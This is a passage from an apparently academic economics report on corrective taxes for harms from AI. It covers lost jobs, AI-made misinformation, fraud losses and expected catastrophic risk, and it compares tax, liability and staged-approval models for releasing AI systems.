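The best evidence on η comes from mass layoffs unrelated to AI. In a 1993 study, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost jobs at struggling firms were still earning about 25% less several years later. For a worker who had earned $60,000, that is a loss of $15,000 a year, or $7,500 in lost sales if λ is 0.5. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that men who lost jobs in mass layoffs when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings over the following decades, compared with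 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8%.

For our worker those losses come to $84,000 and $168,000. Half of each would be $42,000 and $84,000, two and four times the $21,000 in the table. The figures differ because the model has only one period, while a worker's loss can last for decades. But the larger sums would be the wrong charge for lost demand, since even a slow central bank should be able to restore total spending within a few years. The choice of period matters as much as anything else in the formula, and the model provides no basis for choosing it.

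These workers had also held their jobs for years. If AI mainly keeps people from getting their first jobs, the people it harms have no previous wage from which to calculate a loss.

### Has AI reduced employment?

Several studies find declines in employment among young people. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

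Other researchers find little or no change in employment. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and reported in 2025 that chatbots had not measurably changed earnings or hours. They ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Their study is strong evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but it is weak evidence about the agents that companies use now.

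In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring exposure to AI by what people use Anthropic's Claude for. They found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023. They estimated the lost income at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. If these people kept their jobs and their employers kept the difference, most of the $28 billion is a transfer from workers to firms rather than damage to be counted in setting a tax.

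The studies disagree less than they seem to, because a fall in employment among people in their early twenties can be too small to show up in the figures for a whole occupation. They also all compare exposed with unexposed groups, so they can't rule out some other shock that hit the exposed group in the same years. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks the graduate data strengthen the case that AI is responsible, but that the correction in technology hiring could also explain the fall.

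The comparisons also don't measure the change in total employment. Suppose exposed occupations lose 5,000 jobs and all 5,000 people find work in unexposed ones. The gap between the two groups widens by 10,000 jobs, although total employment hasn't changed.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US published an estimate of missing white-collar jobs that could easily be mistaken for the total lost to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their finding that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

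The difference of 1.5 million depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the gap shrinks to about 350,000. The report also lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. *Rough time for office workers* (2026), a February summary from the Burning Glass Institute, dates the start of the decline in core white-collar sectors to late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and few firms could have replaced anyone with it.

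Some evidence points more specifically to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. We would expect this if AI were doing junior work, but we still can't tell from it how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs are due to AI. The damage would total $31.5 billion if AI caused all of the missing jobs and each did $21,000 of damage, or $1.35 billion if it caused a tenth of them and each did $9,000.

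A government that taxes jobs lost to AI has to decide what caused each loss before it can charge anyone, whereas a tax on electricity can rely on a meter.

### Can anyone count AI layoffs?

An obvious way to count jobs lost to AI is to ask employers. Since March 2025, New York has asked firms filing a mandatory mass-layoff notice whether technological innovation or automation was a reason. According to press reports from roughly the first year, no employer had said yes. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report to the federal government every quarter how many jobs they had cut and how many they had left unfilled because of AI.

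A tax on jobs lost to AI would change how firms explain layoffs. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Investors may prefer that explanation to an admission that a company hired too many people. But with a tax of $21,000 per job, Block would have owed $84 million, and firms that now exaggerate the role of AI would have a strong reason to deny it.

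Even an honest employer may not know whether AI caused its layoffs. If a firm uses AI to cut its prices, a competitor that has automated nothing may lose customers and lay people off as a result. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could use payroll records and audits of what firms buy. These would show how many people a firm employs and how much AI it pays for, but not how many people it would have employed without AI's effects.

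Most of the missing jobs may never appear in a layoff notice. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." A firm that automates a department by not replacing people who leave would owe nothing under a tax on layoffs. The tax could reduce hiring further, since every new employee would bring the risk of a future charge.

### Charging for every layoff

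American states already run something close to a corrective tax on layoffs. They fund unemployment benefits with a payroll tax on employers, and a firm's rate rises with the benefits its former workers draw, which economists call experience rating. A laid-off worker costs the fund the same whether AI, a recession or bad management was to blame, so officials don't have to determine why the job ended, which is the hardest thing to measure. Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole argued in 2008 that, in the simplest case, a firm should pay a layoff tax equal to the benefits its former workers receive.

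In practice firms often pay less than that, because states cap the rate and the part of each salary that they tax. Suppose a state taxes the first $10,000 of each worker's pay at between 1% and 6%, and each laid-off worker draws $10,000 in benefits. A firm with 100 workers goes straight from the lowest rate to the highest after a layoff:

| Workers laid off | Benefits paid | Extra tax per year | Years to repay |
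|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $200,000 | $40,000 | 5 |
| 50 | $500,000 | $25,000 | 20 |
| 90 | $900,000 | $5,000 | 180 |

The more workers a firm lays off, the less it pays, because the tax is charged on its remaining payroll. This is a moderate flaw in ordinary downturns, when most firms keep most of their staff, but it nearly exempts a company that replaces almost all its workers with AI and stays in business. A state could fix this by billing the firm directly for each laid-off worker's benefits. That charge still wouldn't cover lost income tax or lost customers, and it would miss graduates who can't claim benefits because they never had a job.

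Paying firms to employ people would reach those graduates. Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes because they lower the cost of hiring and support workers' spending without adding to inflation. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a payment for each job a person still does would change a firm's decision exactly as much as an equal tax on each job it automates. Payroll records already count filled jobs, so nobody would have to identify the ones lost to AI. But the government would also pay for millions of jobs that were never at risk. At $21,000 for each of the 31.9 million white-collar jobs, this would cost about $670 billion a year.

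## Can the damage from AI-made misinformation be priced?

To price the damage from AI-made misinformation, an economist has to start with how often people saw it, then estimate how many believed it and acted on it, and what harm resulted. These estimates are necessary because nobody keeps a count of those people comparable to government job figures.

### Five uncertain factors

The damage is the product of five numbers:

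damage = views × beliefs changed per view × actions per changed belief × cost per action × share due to AI

The last factor is the share of the damage that would not have occurred without AI. In an invented example, AI-made posts claim that a safe vaccine is dangerous, and the true value of each factor could be three times the central estimate or a third of it.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
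| Views | 33 million | 100 million | 300 million |
| Beliefs changed per 1,000 views | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Changed beliefs that lead to a missed vaccination | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Cost to other people of each missed vaccination | $333 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Share due to AI | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Damage | $12,000 | $3 million | $729 million |

The highest total is about 59,000 times the lowest. But the five errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty is 3 to the power √5, or a factor of about 12 in each direction. The likely damage is then between $260,000 and $35 million.

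A tax per view would remove one of the five uncertainties, because platforms count views. The central estimate is 3 cents per view, but the other four uncertainties could make it nine times too high or too low, so the right rate is probably between a third of a cent and 27 cents. By the formula for a wrong rate, a 3-cent tax would achieve 21% of the possible gain if the true damage were 27 cents. If the true damage were a third of a cent, the tax would cause a net loss 63 times as large as the gain from the right rate. Muller's range for electricity is proportionally much narrower, from $39 to $122 per megawatt-hour.

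### Measuring the chain for Covid vaccines

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand did most of this calculation in 2024 for vaccine stories that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021, before chatbots were widely used. In experiments with 18,725 people, they measured how much stories changed readers' intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links and weighted each prediction by the link's views.

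Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view than other vaccine-sceptical stories, but few people saw them. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged sceptical stories lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. MIT Sloan (2024) attributes the larger effect to misleading content from mainstream news sources, such as an accurate *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died after a vaccination, which drew about 55 million views.

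The researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if they had not seen the sceptical content. At the invented $1,000 per missed vaccination, the unflagged stories did $3 billion of damage and the flagged ones about $65 million. A tax on fact-checked falsehoods would therefore have covered about 2% of the damage. The estimate may be too high, because it adds up the effects of separate views, and someone who has read nine frightening stories may hardly react to the tenth. But correcting for this would not obviously change the flagged stories' share of the damage.

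### How much AI-made falsehood do people see?

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 posts on X that other users had publicly corrected between January 2023 and January 2025. About 7.3% contained AI-made content. These posts received 40% more views on average than the others, so they accounted for about 17 billion of the sample's 168 billion views, or roughly 10%. They were also more often entertainment, and a language model rated 77% of them as having low believability, compared with 62% of the other misleading posts. The sample leaves out falsehoods that nobody corrected, and image and video generators have improved since January 2025.

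Views are also a poor guide to harm. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) assessed 112 suspected AI fakes that the British charity Full Fact had investigated. They judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause a specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. More than half of the fakes with at least a million views were among these 66. A fake video of a Conservative MP announcing his defection received only about 2,000 views, but MPs discussed it at Prime Minister's Questions.

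Under the formula for unequal units, a flat charge on all 112 fakes would achieve only 41% of the gain from charging each according to its harm, even if the 46 potentially harmful ones all did equal damage. The true share is probably lower, because the 46 range from health scams to posts that might contribute to a riot.

### From seeing to believing

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, each instructed to persuade them. On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up with one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

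Most of this persuasion did not depend on false claims. In fact-checking, 19% of the models' claims were rated inaccurate. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. If false claims contribute to persuasion in proportion to their number, they account for about 1.8 of the 9.4 points, and 0.7 points after a month. The rest isn't damage from misinformation, though it may worry people for other reasons.

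Experiments on elections have found smaller effects. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes one with over 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Kamala Harris supporters who talked to a chatbot that favoured Donald Trump moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale. Participants had agreed to take part and, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

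AI persuasion may be much weaker in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested chatbots that slipped universal basic income into conversations about other things. Sentences mentioning it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when a chatbot argued openly. Participants who had more than twice as many of these conversations as others were no more persuaded.

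Estimates of the effect per view therefore differ widely. The flagged Facebook stories had about 8.7 million views, so their estimated effect is 1.3 lost vaccination intentions per 100 views. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) assumes that a real political advertisement persuades one voter for every 2,000 times it appears, or 0.05 per 100. The first figure is 27 times the second, though they concern different subjects. In the invented example, the high value was only nine times the low one.

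### From believing to acting

A changed belief harms outsiders only once somebody acts on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

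The kinds of conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose most among those who already supported it.

This is a serious problem for the five-factor calculation. An economist can't multiply a change in belief from one study by a rate of action from another, because the people who change their minds may not be the people who act. Researchers would have to combine the two factors into one by measuring the effect of exposure on action directly. So far they have done this for low-effort actions in paid surveys. Refusing a vaccine or joining a riot is a much bigger step, and an average may miss the rare person who takes it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues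 give the example of "Pizzagate", a false story about a child sex ring that led one believer to fire a gun in a Washington restaurant.

### What would have happened without AI?

In the *Framework* study, a conversation with AI and a conventional campaign video each raised support for a policy on immigrants' college fees by about 13 points, and about 5 points of that remained a month later. AI was therefore no more persuasive than the video among people who had to watch or talk. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that AI does have an advantage in written debate, even over elite debaters, including four world champions.

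The bigger change may be in cost. The *Framework* study puts the computing for a conversation at about 5 cents, and estimates that conventional advertising costs about $100 for each voter persuaded. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 5 cents leaves out the expense of getting a voter to talk to a chatbot. AI is responsible for most of the damage if cheap production greatly increases the falsehoods people see, but for little of it if AI-made fakes mostly take attention from fakes that people would have made by hand. None of these experiments can show which is happening, because the researchers chose what participants would see.

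A tax collector would have trouble even identifying the AI-made items. Full Fact's investigators were certain of AI involvement in only 33 of the 112 cases, and almost certain in another 13.

### Two published totals

The best-known estimate of the worldwide cost of misinformation, $78 billion a year, comes from a 2019 report by the cybersecurity company CHEQ and Roberto Cavazos, an economist at the University of Baltimore. Half of it, $39 billion, is for stock-market losses, and appears to rest on an assumption that fake news puts about 0.05% of share values at risk. Another $17 billion is for financial misinformation in the United States, and $9 billion is for health misinformation. Most of the rest is what organisations spend to protect their reputations and platforms.

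The stock-market half of the total is mainly a pecuniary effect. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and American shares lost about $136 billion within minutes. Prices recovered almost as fast. Investors who sold at the bottom lost money to those who bought from them. False news can do real damage by directing investment to the wrong companies or making people afraid to invest, but a fall in share prices does not measure that damage. The total also dates from before generative AI was in common use, so AI's share of it was close to zero.

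The second estimate, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in October 2021, put the cost of Covid vaccine misinformation in the United States at $50 million to $300 million a day. The researchers estimated that people's decisions not to get vaccinated were doing about $1 billion of harm a day, counting deaths, illness and hospital care. They then assumed that misinformation caused between 5% and 30% of that harm, and this assumption accounts for the entire sixfold range.

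Much of the $1 billion was harm to the unvaccinated themselves, so that part would count toward a corrective tax only as an internality, and only for people who had been misled.

Neither total could support a tax rate, because neither comes with a count of the false items that did the damage, which is needed to calculate the damage per item. The Facebook study is a better model because it starts from the number of views, although it would also need a price for each missed vaccination.

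### Elections, trust and corrected beliefs

For some of the most feared effects, the cost factor has no agreed value. The $100 per persuaded voter is what a campaign would have to pay, and it doesn't measure what society loses when the voter changes sides. Nobody downwind wants more smoke, but about half the voters may be pleased with an election result that a fake video helped bring about. Voters on both sides might agree that the deception was wrong and still disagree about whether it made the country worse off.

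The effect of one more fake also depends on how close the vote is. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, while in 2020 Joe Biden won California by about 5 million. The same fake could have changed the outcome in Florida but not in California. By Weitzman's reasoning, a threshold like this favours a limit over a tax, and many American states ban lies about when and where to vote.

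Lost trust is equally hard to price. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that 94 of the 112 fakes were substantially misleading and so gave people another reason to distrust what they see. Some distrust is useful, because people who doubt fake videos are harder to fool. Distrust does damage when people stop believing true reports, so researchers would have to measure the two separately. They would also have to allow for the effect of warnings. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, whom Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite, found in 2024 that alarm about disinformation can itself make people less satisfied with democracy.

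Chatbots also correct false beliefs, and a tax should account for this. In a 2024 experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a conversation with AI reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Suppose one conversation in a hundred does $50 of harm to outsiders and two others each prevent the same amount. The average conversation then has a net external benefit of 50 cents, so a flat tax on conversations would make things worse, though a charge on only the harmful one would still help.

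### Errors that harm the user

Language models sometimes invent facts without anyone intending it, which engineers call hallucination. Faivre and Cen count two costs of this: the time people spend checking answers and the losses from decisions based on wrong answers. When both fall on a user who knows that chatbots make mistakes, neither is an external cost. That user will pay less for an unreliable model or switch to a better one, so the developer already has a reason to improve it. If users overestimate the model's reliability, the case for a tax again rests on an internality.

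An AI error becomes an external cost when it harms people other than the user. In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Avi-Yonah (2025) describes a lawyer who copied invented court cases into a brief, which wasted the time of everyone who had to look for them. Police in the West Midlands used a chatbot's error to justify banning supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match.

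When someone uses AI to spread deliberate falsehoods, almost all the harm falls on people other than the user and the developer. A propagandist wants convincing fakes, and competition between developers gives him better ones. The same is true of scammers, but the harm they do is easier to price because the victim loses a known sum.

### A tax on hallucinations

*Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tax aimed at errors of this kind. Each AI program would become a separate legal person inside its own company. Its owner would score the program on how often it hallucinates or uses copyrighted work, and the tax authority would audit the score. A higher score would mean a higher tax rate on the program's income. The countries where its users live would collect the tax.

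The argument for a tax is that lawsuits are too slow and expensive. A copyright case over Google's scanning of library books took ten years. Most people defamed by a chatbot can't afford to sue, and they would struggle to sue as a group because each false statement is different. This argument fits Shavell's view that a tax should make up for the suits nobody brings, and it is the strongest part of the proposal.

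Neither an error rate nor income measures damage. Suppose each percentage point of hallucination adds one point to the tax rate. A company that earns $1 billion from a film-trivia chatbot would save $10 million by removing one point of error. A company that earns $10 million from a chatbot that advises on drug doses would save only $100,000, and one that makes a loss would save nothing. Avi-Yonah would use different indices for different kinds of harm, but to weight them correctly, officials would need to know the cost of each error, and they lack that figure.

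He also says that the ideal regulatory tax raises no revenue, because it eliminates the behaviour. Pigou's rule, by contrast, would allow errors when preventing them costs more than the harm they do. A chatbot can always avoid errors by refusing to answer, but that would help nobody.

Taxing AI systems doesn't seem to require making them legal persons. The United States already varies its "gas guzzler" tax by car model without making any car a legal person. Eyal (2026) reports that another tax scholar, Assaf Harpaz, objects that AI systems have no legal personhood today and that people would bear the tax anyway. Avi-Yonah accepts that people would bear it, since he wants to influence those who run the company. Separate companies could also do harm, because they would shield the owner's other assets from lawsuits, as they did for asbestos producers.

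A tax on hallucinations would also miss deliberate disinformation. A model that writes exactly the lie its user asked for has not hallucinated.

### Who decides what is false?

A tax on false content raises a free-speech objection because the government has to decide what is false. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper, partly because a government that can single out the press for taxation can use that power to threaten it. In 1987 the Court rejected an Arkansas sales tax that exempted magazines on certain subjects, since officials had to read a magazine to know whether the tax applied. In 2012 it ruled that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false.

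The law on chatbots is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Her position would not help defend a tax on people who post AI-made videos, because those people are clearly expressing something themselves.

The objection also applies outside the United States, because a company that pays more when auditors disagree with its chatbot will train the chatbot to agree with them or to avoid disputed subjects. Avi-Yonah and colleagues note that their index would not require a rigorous finding of defamation. That makes the tax cheaper to run but removes the protection a court hearing gives a speaker who may be right.

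A narrower tax, on errors that anyone can check, would be easier to defend. Auditors could test whether the court cases a model cites exist and whether its dates are correct, much as regulators test fuel economy. This would cover some errors that harm outsiders, but not the unflagged stories that caused most of the measured damage on Facebook. Taxing those stories would have meant taxing the *Chicago Tribune* for an accurate report of a doctor's death. A tax on tokens or advertising revenue would not require judging content, but it would fall mostly on harmless text.

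## Can security risks be taxed before the harm occurs?

Criminals already use AI to defraud people and break into computer systems, and the police count some of the losses. Nobody has yet used AI to shut down a national power grid or spread an engineered disease, so a tax on that danger would have to be based on its estimated probability rather than on recorded losses. Fraud losses are easier to estimate, but it is still hard to tell from the official figures how much of the damage AI causes.

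### What the police figures count

Americans reported $20.9 billion of losses from internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The 22,364 complaints that involved AI accounted for $893 million, or 4.3%, of the losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
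| Fake payment requests to businesses | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance scams and similar | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Data breaches | $435 million | $4 million | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The AI column is too low because, as the trade site PPC Land points out, a complaint counts as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI. Someone who sends money after hearing a cloned voice may never find out that the voice was fake. The figure for ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until the victim pays, is also too low. The FBI's total normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and repair costs, and some victims report no loss at all. The total averages about $9,000 a complaint, far less than it must cost to close a factory or a hospital ward for a week.

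Many victims also never contact the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tried to correct for this. It estimated that online crime truly cost $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the group seems to have applied the same multiplier to all losses. That accounts for unreported crimes but leaves AI's share of the losses at 4.3%, because it doesn't adjust for victims who reported a crime without noticing that AI was involved.

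The $893 million figure is a reasonable minimum for reported losses in which AI played some part, but a corrective tax has to be based on the losses that would not have happened without AI. The FBI says that criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. Without AI, these groups could still send messages by hand. If a group steals $100 with a chatbot's help and would have stolen $80 without it, AI accounts for $20. Nobody has measured that difference, so the damage AI caused could be well below or well above $893 million.

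A tax on AI use would not be effective against fraud even if the harm were measured exactly. The average AI-related complaint involves a loss of about $40,000, while a persuasive conversation costs a few cents in computing, so doubling or tripling the price of AI would hardly affect a scammer's profit. A charge per token also gives developers no reason to block criminal accounts or make cloned voices easier to detect, which could reduce fraud far more than the tax would.

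### A probability instead of a count

The external cost of a catastrophe that has not happened is an expected cost, which is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. If an AI-assisted attack would do $1 trillion of damage, its expected cost is $1 trillion multiplied by the probability of the attack.

| Chance of the attack each year | Expected cost per year | Chance of ten years without an attack |
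|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 90.4% |

People who agree about the loss can therefore disagree a hundredfold about the tax. Experience would resolve this disagreement very slowly, because ten quiet years are likely under all three beliefs. It would take about 300 quiet years to cast doubt on the 1-in-100 belief, under which so long a run has only a 5% chance. AI systems change so much in a year that even a long safe record would be weak evidence about the next model.

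Uncertainty alone does not rule out a tax. A regulator who thinks the lowest and highest beliefs are equally likely can average the charges they imply, which gives $5.05 billion. Almost all of that comes from the higher belief, 1 in 100. If the regulator gave that belief a 10% weight instead of 50%, the charge would fall to about $1.1 billion. The rate therefore depends on how much weight officials give the higher belief, and they have no data for choosing that weight.

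### How far a value of life goes

Economists can say more about the loss than about its probability. American agencies value preventing a death at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds on this calculation to estimate what share of its income a country should spend on preventing AI from killing everyone.

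His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. He counts only people alive today, and any concern for later generations would raise these figures. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special weight on the distant future, justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

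These numbers are startling, but Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. He also varies his assumptions widely and finds that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most cases.

The exceptions matter for a tax. With his other main assumptions unchanged, the best level of spending in Jones's equation is zero once the risk falls below about 0.24%, because even the first dollar no longer buys enough safety. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should therefore want to spend 15.8% of output, while someone who puts it at 0.01% should want to spend nothing. In his simulations, Jones varies the risk between 0% and 2%, a range he chose himself. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but the researchers have no past extinctions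 to check their estimates against.

Jones's result is also a budget for safety work, not a tax rate. To tax the release of a model, a regulator would need to know how much that release adds to the risk. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A release that raised the chance of extinction by one in a million would therefore have an expected cost of $3.4 billion, and one that raised it by one in a billion would have an expected cost of $3.4 million. Doubling the value of a life would only double both figures, which is a small change compared with the thousandfold difference between them.

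### When developers and regulators disagree

A government could avoid estimating the probability of harm by charging developers for harm after it occurs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that this works if developers and regulators hold the same beliefs about the danger, but fails if developers are more optimistic than regulators.

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $1 billion and might cause the $1 trillion disaster. A regulator who puts the chance at 1 in 100 expects $10 billion of harm and would not want the model released. A developer who would be liable for the full $1 trillion but puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 expects to pay only $100 million, and so releases it.

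Charging the regulator's $10 billion estimate in advance would stop that release. But Guerreiro and colleagues find that advance taxes fall short, because a developer can also release a product to a limited group first, see what goes wrong and then decide whether to sell it to everyone. Each test user may do some harm, but the test may also prevent a much larger mistake. Optimistic developers underestimate the harm and expect good results, so they test on too many people.

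A simplified example, in which developers must pay for any harm they do, shows why one tax rate cannot fix this. A test on 1 million people would certainly reveal whether a product is safe. The chance of finding out rises with the square root of the number of people, so a test on 250,000 would reveal it half the time. Knowing the answer is worth $100 million. The regulator expects each test user to do $100 more harm than good, so the best test size is 250,000 people. A test of that size has an expected net harm of $25 million and provides information with an expected value of $50 million.

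| Net harm the developer expects per test user | Test size with liability only | With an added tax of $50 per test user | With a limit of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100, like the regulator | 250,000 | 111,000 | 250,000 |
| $80 | 391,000 | 148,000 | 250,000 |
| $50 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |

The $50 tax is right for the most optimistic developer and too high for the other two. A regulator who knew each developer's beliefs could charge each a different rate, but the developers would all pretend to be worried to pay less. The limit works for all three because the regulator doesn't need to know what they think.

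Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. If the regulator expects the benefits to exceed the harm, the developer may release the product to everyone without testing it on a smaller group first. Otherwise the regulator permits a test on a limited number of people, then uses the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the product. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a company limiting a release to learn about its risks. Financial regulators have run similar trials, known as sandboxes, since Britain introduced them in 2015.

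In the model, an advance tax works well for the final decision on wider release and fails only in setting the size of the test. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could match their policy exactly if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that did not choose the right test size. They therefore object to a constant rate per user, not to every advance tax. Kaplow and Shavell similarly objected that Weitzman had compared limits only with a fixed tax.

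Two-stage approval also leaves most of the measurement problem unsolved, because officials still need their own estimate of the expected harm to decide whether a test is necessary, how large it should be and whether the results are good enough. The model uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome, so if the optimistic developer is right, the policy delays a safe product. The model also assumes that a large enough test produces useful information. A trial among ordinary users might reveal that a chatbot helps scammers, but it could easily miss a weakness that only a skilled attacker would exploit. Red-teaming, which means hiring experts to attack the system, is better suited to finding such weaknesses.

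Other economists disagree about how much hidden beliefs matter. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, also favour a limit, with no per-unit tax below it, and would adjust the limit as evidence arrives. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose payments that depend on how far a firm's activity departs from the market average and on an outcome everyone can observe. They show that such payments can produce an efficient result without anyone disclosing what they know. This might suit fraud, where losses appear every year, but in a catastrophe the outcome that determines the payment would come too late.

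### Why other models favour a tax, or delay

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, reaches a much more favourable result for taxes. In his model, researchers choose which of two competing technologies to improve, and either technology may turn out to be harmful. Under one assumption about how research effort produces advances, a tax equal to each technology's expected harm leads to the best possible use of the technologies and the best division of research between them.

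Taxes do well in his model partly because a technology that is too harmful to use now can become worth using later. Suppose a technology does $150 of harm and provides $100 of benefit today, but would provide $200 of benefit after another advance. A $150 tax would stop its use while the harm exceeds the benefit, but researchers would still have a reason to improve it because the next version's benefit would exceed the tax. A ban on its use would remove that reason.

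Gans then assumes that officials can tax a technology only once they have proof that it is harmful. In that case, liability for actual harm does at least as well as the tax, and the tax does at least as well as a ban. People pay no tax on a technology that is only suspected of harm, but if they face liability, they take the possible harm into account. This ranking depends on the harm being moderate. Gans finds that the case for a ban becomes stronger if the damage would exceed the value of even the improved technology.

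Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), argue for slower adoption. In their model, people learn about the danger over time, however much they use the technology, and some of the damage from early use may be irreversible. Waiting therefore brings the same knowledge with less exposure. Waiting teaches people nothing in Gans's main model, where they learn about harm only by using the technology.

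| | How people learn about harm | Do developers and regulators agree about the risk? | What the model favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Limited release | No, and developers' beliefs are hidden | Test limits, then approval |
| Gans | Use | Yes | A tax on expected harm, or liability |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | Yes | Slower adoption |

Each set of assumptions fits some AI risks better than others. Gans's model fits fraud better, because companies learn about fraud mostly from what criminals do with released products, and they can close an account or add a safeguard afterwards. Delay is more attractive for the most dangerous abilities, because developers can learn a good deal from tests before release and a mistake might be permanent. Gans's result also depends on shared beliefs, which are hard to assume for catastrophic risks because AI's pioneers publicly disagree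 about them.

### A firm can lose only what it has

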